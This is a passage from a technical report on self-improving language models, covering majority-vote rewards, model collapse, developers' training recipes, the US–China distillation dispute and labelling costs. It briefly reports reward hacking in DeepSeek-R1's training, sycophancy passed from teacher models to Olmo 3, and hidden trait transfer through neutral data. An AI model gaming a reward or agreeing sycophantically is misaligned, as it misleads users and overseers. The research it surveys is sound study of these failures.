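| $\beta = 0.1$ | 80.9% | 18.6% | 0.5% |
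| $\beta = 0.02$ | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The formula doesn't include correctness, so the model's probabilities change in the same way whichever answer is correct. Accuracy rises from 40% to nearly 100% if A is correct, but falls from 35% to about 0.1% if B is, because the model now almost always answers A.

Sharpening can still raise average accuracy. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, and is well calibrated, so that each answer is right as often as its probability implies. Before training, the model samples from all three, and its average accuracy is $0.40^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.25^2$, or 34.5%. After training, it always gives the most probable answer and is right 40% of the time. Accuracy rises by 5.5 points, but the model now gives almost 100% probability to answers that are wrong 60% of the time. Users can no longer tell which answers to doubt from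 the model's confidence or from how often its attempts agree.

Majority voting has the same weakness. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* considers questions with two possible answers. With enough votes, the majority will be right if the model gives the correct answer more than half the time, and wrong if it gives it less than half the time. At 60%, five votes pick the correct answer 68% of the time and 101 votes about 98% of the time. At 40%, those are the chances of picking the wrong answer, so adding votes lowers accuracy. The second case is common on hard problems, since *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* found that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty. He et al. extend the argument to all intrinsic rewards, including those based on entropy and confidence, and conclude that they all make a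 model more likely to give the answers it already favoured.

A model must also sometimes produce an answer before training can favor it. Huang and colleagues measure how rare the model's most probable answer, $y^*$, is by averaging $1/\pi_0(y^*\mid x)$ over the prompts. In the example, the average is 2.5. For an essay question it might be a million, because the model is very unlikely to produce even the most probable essay word for word. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples proportional to this average. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this requirement for some classes of model.

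In their experiments, choosing the most probable of 50 sampled answers beat choosing one at random for every combination of model and task, but it did not always beat greedy decoding, which picks the likeliest token at each step. One reason is that short answers have higher probabilities than worked solutions, and a model that skips its working makes more mistakes. Training Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on answers chosen this way raised its accuracy by 19% over greedy decoding on the MATH problems but by less than 2% on GSM8K. Both figures are from each run's best checkpoint, so they are on the high side.

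### When wrong votes cancel out

The three-answer example treats each question as if the model trained on it alone. In practice, one update combines hundreds of questions and changes parameters that all of them share. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found that at ordinary batch sizes, a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, and the other questions account for the rest.

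In five Qwen and Llama models, the update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from correct answers, within measurement error. In the first batch for one Qwen model, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, yet the update made the correct answer more likely on 82% of them. Wrong votes pull the parameters in different directions and largely cancel, while correct votes share a direction and add up.

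If each reward is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, the expected update is $1-2\varepsilon$ times the one from correct rewards. With 30% of the rewards wrong, the expected update still points in the right direction but is 40% as large. But when Wilson and colleagues reversed the same share of rewards by a common rule, marking down the longest correct answers and marking up the shortest wrong ones, training no longer moved in the right direction. Learned reward models and rewards for confidence also did measurably worse than voting, because they favor the same kind of answer on every question.

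This explains why loops often improve for a while on questions they get wrong. It also fits what He and colleagues found when they trained on a single problem. With no other problems to outweigh the label, training nearly always strengthened whatever answer the model preferred. Wilson and colleagues do not claim that the benefit lasts. Their comparison covers one update at a time, and the model trained on correct answers still finished ahead. They expect voting to fail where the model makes the same mistake on many questions, as with a widespread misconception. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) may describe such a case. A model trained on its own majority answers to questions about charts became more confident in its wrong answers on the kinds of chart it had misread from the start, notably scatter plots, though the size of the effect varied.

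### A guarantee about confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* is an attempt to prove that repeated rounds are safe. Its reward in round $t$ is $\log \pi_t(y\mid x)$, the log-probability that the current model gives its own answer. Let $y_t^*$ be the model's most probable answer in that round and $n$ the number of training examples per round. The main theorem has three assumptions:

- Some setting of the parameters solves each round's training problem exactly.
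- The model's top answer always has at least some minimum probability $c$, on every prompt and in every round.
- The top answer always beats the runner-up by some margin $\gamma$, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the three-answer example the margin is $\log(40/35)$, or 0.13.

Then, after $T$ rounds with a suitably small KL penalty,

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*\mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{u + v_T}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad u = c^{-1/2}, \qquad v_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2},$$

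leaving out constants and logarithms. The left side is the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own top answer a probability of no more than $1-\delta$. The number $\kappa_0$ is the average of $1/\pi_0(y_0^*\mid x)$, the same measure that Huang and colleagues use, and it is large when the starting model spreads its probability thinly. The term $v_T$ shrinks with every round, and the paper's explanation of why self-rewarding works is that repetition makes a poor start harmless.

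The definition of $c$ weakens that conclusion. It also covers the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. With $c = 0.01$, $u$ is 10 and $v_T$ is at most 10 after one round, so all further rounds together can at most halve the bound.

A larger problem is that the theorem defines success as the model being confident in its own favorite answer. In the three-answer example, the model succeeds whichever answer is correct. According to the paper, the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". The theorem therefore shows that a loop can stabilize, but not that the result is good. It also does not cover written judgments like those Yuan and colleagues used.

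### When a loop runs out of new material

Wang and colleagues' learnable information gain $C_t$ is the extra difficulty that a small language model, freshly trained on the previous round's text, has in predicting the current round's. If $p_t$ is the distribution of text in round $t$ and the small model fits the previous round perfectly, they prove that

$$C_t = \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}\big] + H(p_t) - H(p_{t-1}),$$

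where the entropy $H$ measures how varied the text is. Suppose the loop produces only two kinds of solution. If their shares go from 90% and 10% to an even split, the divergence is 0.51 and the entropy rises by 0.37, so the gain is 0.88. If the shares go from an even split to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37, the entropy falls by 0.37, and the gain is zero. A round that merely concentrates on some of the old solutions counts as containing nothing new, even though the text has changed.

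On this account, a loop passes through three phases. At first the gain is positive and accuracy rises. Then the gain approaches zero and accuracy levels off. If training continues, the model in effect copies its own most probable outputs, and correct but unusual solutions gradually disappear. In one 15-round run, the average number of different correct solutions in eight attempts at a problem fell from 2.64 at the peak to 1.41 at the end.

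The theory has three weaknesses. The proof that the gain declines assumes that successive rounds differ less and less, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The gain also measures novelty, so a round with many new mistakes would score well. Finally, a lack of outside information cannot fully explain the decline. According to the paper's appendix, answers in the run where solutions vanished were graded against the correct ones rather than a majority vote, so the inequality about closed loops did not apply to that run.

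### Model collapse

Model collapse is a related decline, in which each new model learns from text that earlier models wrote. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) summarizes the evidence that such models forget the rare parts of the original data first. Chance alone is enough to cause this. Suppose one text in a thousand mentions some obscure fact, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes a thousand texts for its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. If so, the next model never sees it, and no later model can recover it. Even if the fact survives the first round, it will almost certainly disappear in a later one.

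A lost fact can return if the training set keeps some real data. If half of every training set is the original text, the fact still appears in at least one text in two thousand, even after a model has stopped producing it. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which mixing in real data, or adding generated text to it without discarding any, stabilized training. SPIN's fixed dataset plays a similar role, but it also limits what the model can learn.

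Racca and colleagues study when, in principle, a model's own text does harm. In their game, a generator sees examples from an unknown language and must eventually produce only new, valid strings. An opponent may add the generator's earlier outputs, including mistakes, to the examples. If the generator must succeed after a fixed number of examples that is the same for every language it might face, this replay does no harm. The generator can ignore anything it wrote before, provided it limits its outputs at the start, much as developers use watermarks to keep generated text out of their data. If the number of examples may depend on the language, a generator can succeed on some infinite collections of languages only without replay. The game tests only whether strings are valid, so we can learn little from it about rare facts, but it shows that discarding a model's own text fully solves the problem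 only in some settings.

Self-improvement loops differ from this picture because they select among the generated answers, and selection can add information if the judge is better than chance. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that a model trained on its own majority-vote answers improved and then deteriorated rapidly, while a model trained only on the majority-vote answers that were correct remained stable. The experiment shows that a good filter helps, but it needed the true answers to identify the correct votes, so it doesn't show how a model could filter without them. A poor filter can speed up the loss. In Song and colleagues' experiments, repeated rounds lowered the chance that at least one of many attempts was right, possibly because the models failed to recognize correct answers that they rarely gave.

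### Do superhuman models need superhuman feedback?

In their paper on self-rewarding, Yuan and colleagues posit that superhuman agents will require superhuman feedback, because human preferences may limit a reward model to human-level performance and a frozen reward model cannot improve while the policy trains. Yang and colleagues add that human feedback may stop being informative as models approach their raters' level.

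The first reason confuses what people can do with what they can judge. A spectator who could never beat a chess champion can still see who won, and a mathematician can check a proof that nobody in the department could have found. A model can also come to judge better than any one labeller if it is trained on many labels whose mistakes are independent. Wilson and colleagues calculate that, under that condition, even labels that are wrong 30% of the time still push training in the right direction.

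The second reason is partly right, since reward models do become outdated. But Meta dealt with that by collecting new human labels every week, which did not require superhuman labellers.

The proposed remedy, self-rewarding, is harder to defend. If no model could surpass the source of its feedback, a model that gave itself feedback could not improve either. Self-rewarding can work only if judging is easier than writing, in which case human judges may also be able to guide a model past their own level. The experiment also doesn't show superhuman judgment, because Yuan and colleagues measured their judge by its agreement with human rankings. They expect its improvement to level off in practice.

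The argument is much stronger for tasks that people cannot check well. A reader may be unable to find the flaw in a long legal strategy or a plan for a ten-year clinical program, and the outcome arrives too late to serve as a reward. If raters do no better than chance, their labels carry no information about quality. If they mistake confidence for quality, they will consistently favor confident prose, and training will make the model's prose more confident. Song and colleagues found a similar pattern when models did the judging. With a fixed judge, the gap shrank as the model writing the answers became more capable, because its mistakes were harder to spot. A weaker model could not always improve a stronger one's answers by judging them.

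When people miss flaws in a model's answers, better feedback is necessary, but the model may not be able to provide it. Its judgments help only if it can detect those flaws, and agreement among its own answers is no evidence that it can. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that consensus offers "no independent guarantee of correctness". A developer could instead look for parts of the task that people can check, or for tests that give real-world results sooner.

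### Skills and preferences

Self-improvement works best for skills. The answer to an arithmetic problem follows from the problem and the rules of arithmetic, so a model that knows the rules can use more computation to reach the correct answer. But what people want is a fact about them, which a model can learn only from something they have said, written or done.

If the model has no information about a preference, so that $I(P_t;X)$ is zero, the inequality at the start implies that it will still be zero after any number of closed rounds. Suppose a hospital wants its assistant to discuss doses with nurses but to send patients to a pharmacist. Even if the model writes a thousand answers that all agree, their agreement only shows what the model tends to write.

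Many preferences have left traces in pretraining text, which is full of complaints about rambling answers and praise for clear ones. This is probably why a model with a short grading prompt can improve its own helpfulness. Preferences that are new, local or disputed are harder to learn this way. Suppose the three answers in the earlier example are three ways of breaking bad news, preferred by 40%, 35% and 25% of users. None of them is wrong, but sharpening would still give everyone the first, leaving 60% of users with a manner they like less, while the model's measured confidence rose. To do better, the model needs to know which user it is talking to, and that information has to come from the user. The information can be brief, since one sentence from the hospital would settle the question about doses.

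## What developers of released models say they use

Developers of released models say that in 2022 and 2023 they learned what people want mostly by paying people for examples and preference labels. By 2025 and 2026, people were supplying more of the problems, rules and grading criteria, and models were turning these into much of the training data.

### Three early recipes

For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts and ranked answers for about 33,000. Each ranked prompt gave 6 to 36 pairs, so the rankings contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. The reinforcement-learning stage needed only prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues took all 31,000 from customers who were trying an earlier version of the model on OpenAI's website. OpenAI had notified these customers that it might train on what they typed. Before there were enough customers, the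 contractors also had to write prompts, some based on uses that people had described when they joined the waiting list.

Meta bought labels on a larger scale. It added about 1.5 million comparisons from public collections to the 1.4 million from its own annotators. *Llama 2* also reports a rough test of the labels' value, in which GPT-4 picked the better answer in pairs that Meta's annotators had already judged. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on 58.6% of the helpfulness pairs and 58.1% of the safety pairs, while Meta's best reward models agreed on 63.2% and 64.5%. The reward models had learned from the same annotators, so this does not prove that they judged better in general, but it shows that GPT-4 with a one-line prompt would not have reproduced the labels Meta paid for. In 35% of the safety pairs, both answers were unsafe, so the label could only mark the less bad one.

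Anthropic removed human labels from one part of the process. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how the company trained an assistant to be harmless using 16 written principles, with no human ratings of harm. The procedure has four steps:

1. A model that RLHF has already made helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply. Asked for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, for example, it recommends an app.
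2. The same model criticizes its answer under a principle drawn at random, then rewrites it. The new answer advises against the intrusion. The program makes four such revisions per prompt, and a pretrained model learns to imitate them.
3. That model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a feedback model picks the less harmful one according to another randomly drawn principle. One principle asks which reply a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.
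4. A reward model learns from these choices and from human labels on helpfulness, and reinforcement learning proceeds as usual.

The feedback model made 182,831 comparisons and people made 135,296, so people supplied about 43% of the preference labels. People also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a model wrote the rest. For harmlessness alone, the method comes close to self-improvement in the strict sense, because it used no stronger model.

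Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained with human labels on harm. But the models trained with human labels were judged by a different standard from the one they were trained on. The annotators behind those older labels had simply chosen the more harmless answer, which was often evasive, whereas Anthropic told the later crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained a refusal.

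Written principles also have practical appeal. When Anthropic changed its mind about evasive answers, it could express the change in a few sentences, while the old labels still reflected the old instructions. But models that trained for too long told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most provocative prompts, so the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction.

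### DeepSeek-R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The first, R1-Zero, was trained from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base using reinforcement learning with GRPO, without any SFT. Programs supplied the whole reward, part of it for a correct final answer or code that passed its tests, and the rest for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The team avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because policies learn to exploit them in long runs and retraining the reward models takes more computing.

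R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, the model that DeepSeek intended people to use, the team returned to the pretrained model and added examples and preference labels in stages:

| Stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| SFT on thousands of readable examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
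| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| SFT on selected reasoning and general data | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with checks and reward models | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

IF-Eval measures whether answers obey instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. ArenaHard uses GPT-4 to judge answers to difficult user requests. The model trained on readable examples followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower on AIME. Guo and colleagues attribute the lower score to having few examples, and later training stages made up the difference.

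DeepSeek's own chat model, DeepSeek-V3, provided the preference labels for helpfulness. It judged each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and the team kept 66,000 pairs on which the average verdict was clear. They also matched the lengths of chosen and rejected answers to limit length bias. The team used these preferences to train the policy only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking.

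That last stage raised the AlpacaEval score by about 25 points and the ArenaHard score by about 17, but the IF-Eval score by only 5. The ArenaHard gain probably overstates the improvement. DeepSeek-V3 judged the training pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format, so the policy was trained to meet that benchmark's criteria.

Guo and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning depends less on large-scale human annotation than on hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power. R1-Zero's results support this for mathematics and code. DeepSeek still relied on people to produce supervised data for tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing. It trained its safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe under written guidelines, but DeepSeek's description of that model does not specify whether people or a model did the labeling.

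Even R1-Zero may have learned indirectly from another company's models. Its base model learned from web pages, and Guo and colleagues observed that some of these contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They say they did not add such text on purpose. Any developer that pretrains on recent web pages has the same problem, and none can easily tell how much its model learned from text written by earlier ones.

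### Kimi K2, Olmo 3 and Claude

Moonshot's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 describes applying self-judgment to a large released model. K2 writes several answers to an open-ended request, then acts as critic and compares them in pairs against rubrics, some of which Moonshot's staff wrote for particular kinds of request. The critic first learned to judge from public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating it on problems with checkable answers, hoping this would also keep its judgment of essays sound. This addresses a weakness of the early self-rewarding loops, which did not train their judges further in judging.

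The Allen Institute for AI built Olmo 3 in the open, and its training relies heavily on other developers' models. The training stages are SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two sets of 125,000 pairs in the DPO stage. In one set, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one, so no judge was needed. A GPT model acted as judge for the other set.

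The first set follows a method called Delta Learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that the usefulness of a preference pair depends more on the difference between its answers than on how good either one is. Imitating the team's strong answers no longer improved the model, but pairing them with much worse answers made them useful again. Sharma and colleagues found that preference training added little after a model had imitated a strong teacher, so Olmo 3 may be a case where a clearer contrast between answers helps.

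In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long explanatory document, *Claude's Constitution*. Anthropic explains in the accompanying post, *Claude's new constitution*, that a model needs to understand the reasons for a rule to apply it in situations nobody foresaw. The company uses the document at various stages of training. Claude also uses it to write data that can train later versions of Claude, including conversations in which the constitution matters, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers.

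The post gives no quantities and does not mention human labels, so readers can't tell whether Claude's rankings have replaced human ones or only added to them. Anthropic evidently still buys some kind of human work, since the data vendor Mercor names it as a top customer.

The next table summarizes these accounts. "None reported" means that the developer describes no such source, though it may have used one.

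| Model | Human examples | Human preference labels | Stronger-model outputs | The model's own outputs | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Answers to about 13,000 prompts | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | None reported | Answers for people to rank and the reward model to score | None reported |
| Constitutional AI (2022) | 16 principles, a few worked examples | 135,296, on helpfulness | None reported | Revised answers, 182,831 harmlessness labels | None reported |
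| Llama 2 (2023) | 27,540 | 1,418,091, plus public data | For smaller versions, answers from the largest | Best answers by reward-model score | None reported |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | For tasks without a reliable check | None reported for helpfulness | None added on purpose in pretraining; US agencies allege later use | Selected answers, 66,000 pairs judged by DeepSeek-V3 | About 80,000 problems |
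| Kimi K2 (2025) | Rubrics | Some, to start the critic | US agencies allege use | Answers and comparisons | Yes, also for training the critic |
| Olmo 3, after SFT (2025) | – | None in the two large sets | 125,000 pairs from Qwen models, 125,000 judged by a GPT model | Attempts at checkable tasks | Yes |
| Claude (2026) | The constitution; otherwise undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Conversations, answers and rankings, in undisclosed amounts | Undisclosed |

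### Training without a stronger teacher

The developer of the strongest model can't use Olmo 3's recipe, because there is no stronger model to copy. The accounts above suggest several substitutes.

A model doesn't need a teacher when a program can check its answers, as in R1-Zero's training. A developer can also pay the full cost of training for its largest model only, then train smaller models on that model's outputs, as Meta did with Llama 2 and DeepSeek did with R1. The largest model still needs another source of feedback.

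For behavior that no program can check, Anthropic has the model itself judge answers against a written document of principles. A model that has just read a relevant principle can judge an answer by it more reliably than it would follow that principle without the reminder, and training then makes the better behavior habitual. The new information comes from the people who wrote the document, and the method works only as well as the model can understand and apply it.

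Delta Learning also suggests that a leading developer could pair its own model's answers with those of an old, small model, if the contrast within a pair matters more than the quality of the better answer. Wang and colleagues did something similar by taking rejected answers from an earlier version of the model they were training. But such pairs don't help correct mistakes that both models make equally often, and the hardest remaining mistakes are probably of that kind.

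Developers behind the frontier have access to stronger models but may lack permission to train on their outputs. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, OpenAI restricts the use of its models' outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic restricts training competing systems without its permission. These terms apply to American rivals as well as Chinese ones. They do not cover open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for others to download. This helps explain why an American institute took its strong answers from an Alibaba model.

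### The dispute over distillation

In a joint advisory on September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of ignoring such terms on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said that distillation was the core of how these companies develop models. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations against three of the six earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

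The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that US agencies accuse Moonshot of collecting millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT models from mid-2025, and Z.AI of collecting billions of tokens. The companies allegedly spread their requests over many accounts and resellers to hide the requests' origin. Some prompts asked a model to explain the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which is a way to obtain reasoning that the provider does not sell. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, adds that the agencies accuse the companies of saving money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

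The charge against DeepSeek does not directly contradict the company's account. Guo and colleagues deny deliberately using OpenAI's outputs in a late phase of pretraining. The agencies allege that DeepSeek used American models to generate training data for R1, which could have happened after pretraining. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* lists the American models allegedly used. One of them, Grok 4, came out about six months after R1, so at least part of the alleged copying must have been for later models or versions.

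The advisory also criticizes DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure for leaving out the cost of distilled data. The figure covers computing, and other developers' computing figures leave out data too, but the warning is a fair one for anyone who took $5.6 million for the whole cost of the model. Adding what DeepSeek paid for distilled answers might not change the figure much. A million answers of 3,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, would cost $45,000. A million tasks written by engineers, at the $720 each estimated earlier, would cost $720 million. Distillation is attractive because the teacher's developer has already paid for the work that made the answers good, so the student's developer pays only for the answers.

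China's government has given two replies that are hard to reconcile. Its Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless but also defended distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chan reports that the Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance. In private talks in July, Chinese officials had told their American counterparts that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitment.

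The Commerce Ministry added that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers that build products on Chinese open models, and Olmo 3 was trained on Qwen's answers. These cases differ from the distillation of American models, because Alibaba published Qwen's weights for others to use, while the American companies sell access under terms that forbid training a competitor. Distillation itself is legal, and the two governments are arguing about how the companies obtained the answers.

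They also disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that distillation is widespread, but the examples it reported are modest. In one from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and trained a Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples. In another, Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

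The alleged volumes are large enough to matter. R1's reinforcement learning used about 80,000 checkable problems, so millions of well-chosen exchanges could shape a model considerably. Measuring the benefit would require comparing a Chinese model with a copy trained without the American answers, which nobody outside the companies can do. R1-Zero's rise on AIME shows that a developer can gain a great deal in mathematics from automatic checks alone. For general helpfulness, Sharma and colleagues' success with imitation suggests that training on another model's answers is more useful. Distillation has probably helped these companies substantially, particularly outside mathematics and code, but the public evidence does not establish that it was the main help.

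The developer of a student model also depends on continued access to the teacher. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at detecting distillation. The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs.

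### What a student inherits

Olmo 3 also shows that a student model can acquire habits from its teachers that nobody selected. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the 7-billion-parameter version's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled in the DPO stage, and that the later reinforcement learning did not remove it. Preference pairs made from Qwen's large and small models raised the rate more than pairs judged by a GPT model.

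The formulas behind DPO suggest how this can happen. Suppose a strong model with probabilities $p_s$ writes every chosen answer and a weak model with probabilities $p_w$ writes every rejected one. If a pair contains answers $a$ and $b$, the odds that $a$ is the chosen one are

$$\frac{p_s(a\mid x)\,p_w(b\mid x)}{p_s(b\mid x)\,p_w(a\mid x)}.$$

In the Bradley-Terry formula, the logarithm of these odds is the difference between the two rewards. The reward that fits the data is therefore $\log\big(p_s(y\mid x)/p_w(y\mid x)\big)$, and the exact solution for the policy is

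$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_s(y\mid x)}{p_w(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

SPIN's formula is the special case in which the model being trained writes the rejected answers. The reward is high for any behavior more common in the strong model than in the weak one, whether that is correct reasoning or giving in to the user.

For example, suppose that when users state a mistaken view, the strong model agrees 30% of the time and the weak model 20%. A student that starts at 20% ends at 30% if $\beta = 1$, but at 98% if $\beta = 0.1$. Real training stops well short of the exact solution, so the effect is smaller. The formula also applies only to prompts like those in the data. The Olmo pairs passed on the habit through neutral material, so it must have spread from prompts unrelated to agreeing. A judge that reads both answers will sometimes prefer the weaker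 model's, so the labels follow the strong model's habits less closely. This is probably part of why the judged pairs did less harm.

Filtering the training data for an unwanted trait may not keep a student model from learning it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that when a teacher model that preferred owls wrote only sequences of numbers, a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student had started from the same base model. This makes it a particular concern for developers that have no stronger model to use as a teacher and so use their own earlier models.

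Teacher models also pass on errors, and some of these may soon be deliberate. The US advisory recommends that providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web points out that a customer whom a provider wrongly suspects would also get worse answers and have no way of knowing. A developer that trains on such answers would need to check them first, using automatic tests where they exist and people elsewhere, and would then be paying for much of the work that distillation was supposed to save.

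## The cost of each method worked out on one example

Suppose a developer wants 100,000 pairs of answers, each with the better answer labeled. That is slightly more than OpenAI's public set of human-labeled summaries, and about a fourteenth of what Meta collected for Llama 2. The developer can get the labels from paid raters, a stronger model, or the model being trained.

### What the labels cost in 2023

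Lee and colleagues estimated the price of one label from each source. A Reddit post and its two summaries came to 304 words on average. Google Cloud's annotation service charged between $90 and $129 for 1,000 units of 50 words, or about $0.11 a unit, so a human label cost

$$\frac{304}{50} \times \$0.11 \approx \$0.67.$$

For the AI label they used GPT-4's prices, although their own labeller was PaLM 2 L. GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens written. The prompt had 830 tokens and the model's explanation 61, and the program judged every pair twice, once in each order:

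$$2 \times \left(830 \times \frac{\$0.03}{1000} + 61 \times \frac{\$0.06}{1000}\right) \approx \$0.057.$$

Lee and colleagues round this to $0.06. At their prices, 100,000 labels cost about $67,000 from people and $6,000 from GPT-4.

They acknowledge that the estimate leaves out the cost of training raters, paying experts more and setting up the AI labeller. The formula also counts only the labeller's first reading of the prompt, but the labeller reads it again after writing its explanation. Without a discount for repeated text, the second reading raises the price to about $0.11 a label, or $11,000 for the job.

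The team also used 3,000 to 4,000 existing human labels per task to find a good prompt. A developer without such labels would have to buy them, and 3,500 labels at $0.67 each cost about $2,300. With both additions, the AI labels cost about $13,400, which is a fifth of the cost of human labeling instead of less than a tenth.

### The AI labels at December 2026 prices

Token prices have fallen a lot since then. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 and $0.50 on a September price list from the company. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.045 and $0.27 on December 4, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%*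 (2026).

With the original token counts, the job involves 166 million tokens of reading and 12.2 million of writing:

| Labeller | Price per million tokens, read / written | 100,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in 2023 | $30 / $60 | $5,712 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $1,816 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.045 / $0.27 | $11 |

Small models have quickly become cheaper. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the summer's price cuts. In June, GPT-5.6 Luna cost $1 and $6, so the same job would have cost $239, ten times as much as with its successor in September. Prices also change from one day to the next. On December 3, the job would have cost $24 with V4 Flash, because the model's price for reading was nearly three times what it was a day later.

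The figure for the strongest models is probably too low, because 61 tokens is a very short judgment for them. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers cannot turn off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra, and its successor probably works the same way. A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, and the customer pays for those tokens. If each judgment takes 1,000 tokens, the job costs about $9,300, more than it did with GPT-4 in 2023. Batch processing, in which the customer waits longer for the results, would lower the price. Anthropic's rate card for its previous generation of models halves the price for batch jobs, and with that discount the labels would cost about $4,700.

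Another drawback of reasoning is that OpenAI's interface doesn't supply next-token probabilities while a GPT-6 model is reasoning. The developer gets only a choice, not the graded labels that Lee and colleagues used, and would have to ask several times and pay each time to estimate a probability. GPT-6 Luna can work without reasoning.

### The human labels at expert prices

Human labels, by contrast, have become more expensive as developers have moved from crowdworkers to experts. At the $3.75 calculated earlier for a comparison by a $30-an-hour rater, 100,000 labels cost $375,000. Zhu and Kang assume $100 per human-labeled item, at which the same job costs $10 million. If the vendor pays its labelers two thirds of its revenue, $100 buys about 33 minutes from an engineer at $120 an hour. That seems a reasonable amount of time for comparing two long programs, but far too long for comparing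 two summaries of a Reddit post.

At $100 an item, the human labels cost roughly 1,000 times as much as labels from a top reasoning model and over 900,000 times as much as labels from V4 Flash. These ratios compare only prices. The labels may not be equally good, and a label that is right half the time has no value. Developers pay for experts mainly where they don't trust a model's judgment.

### The bill for self-improvement

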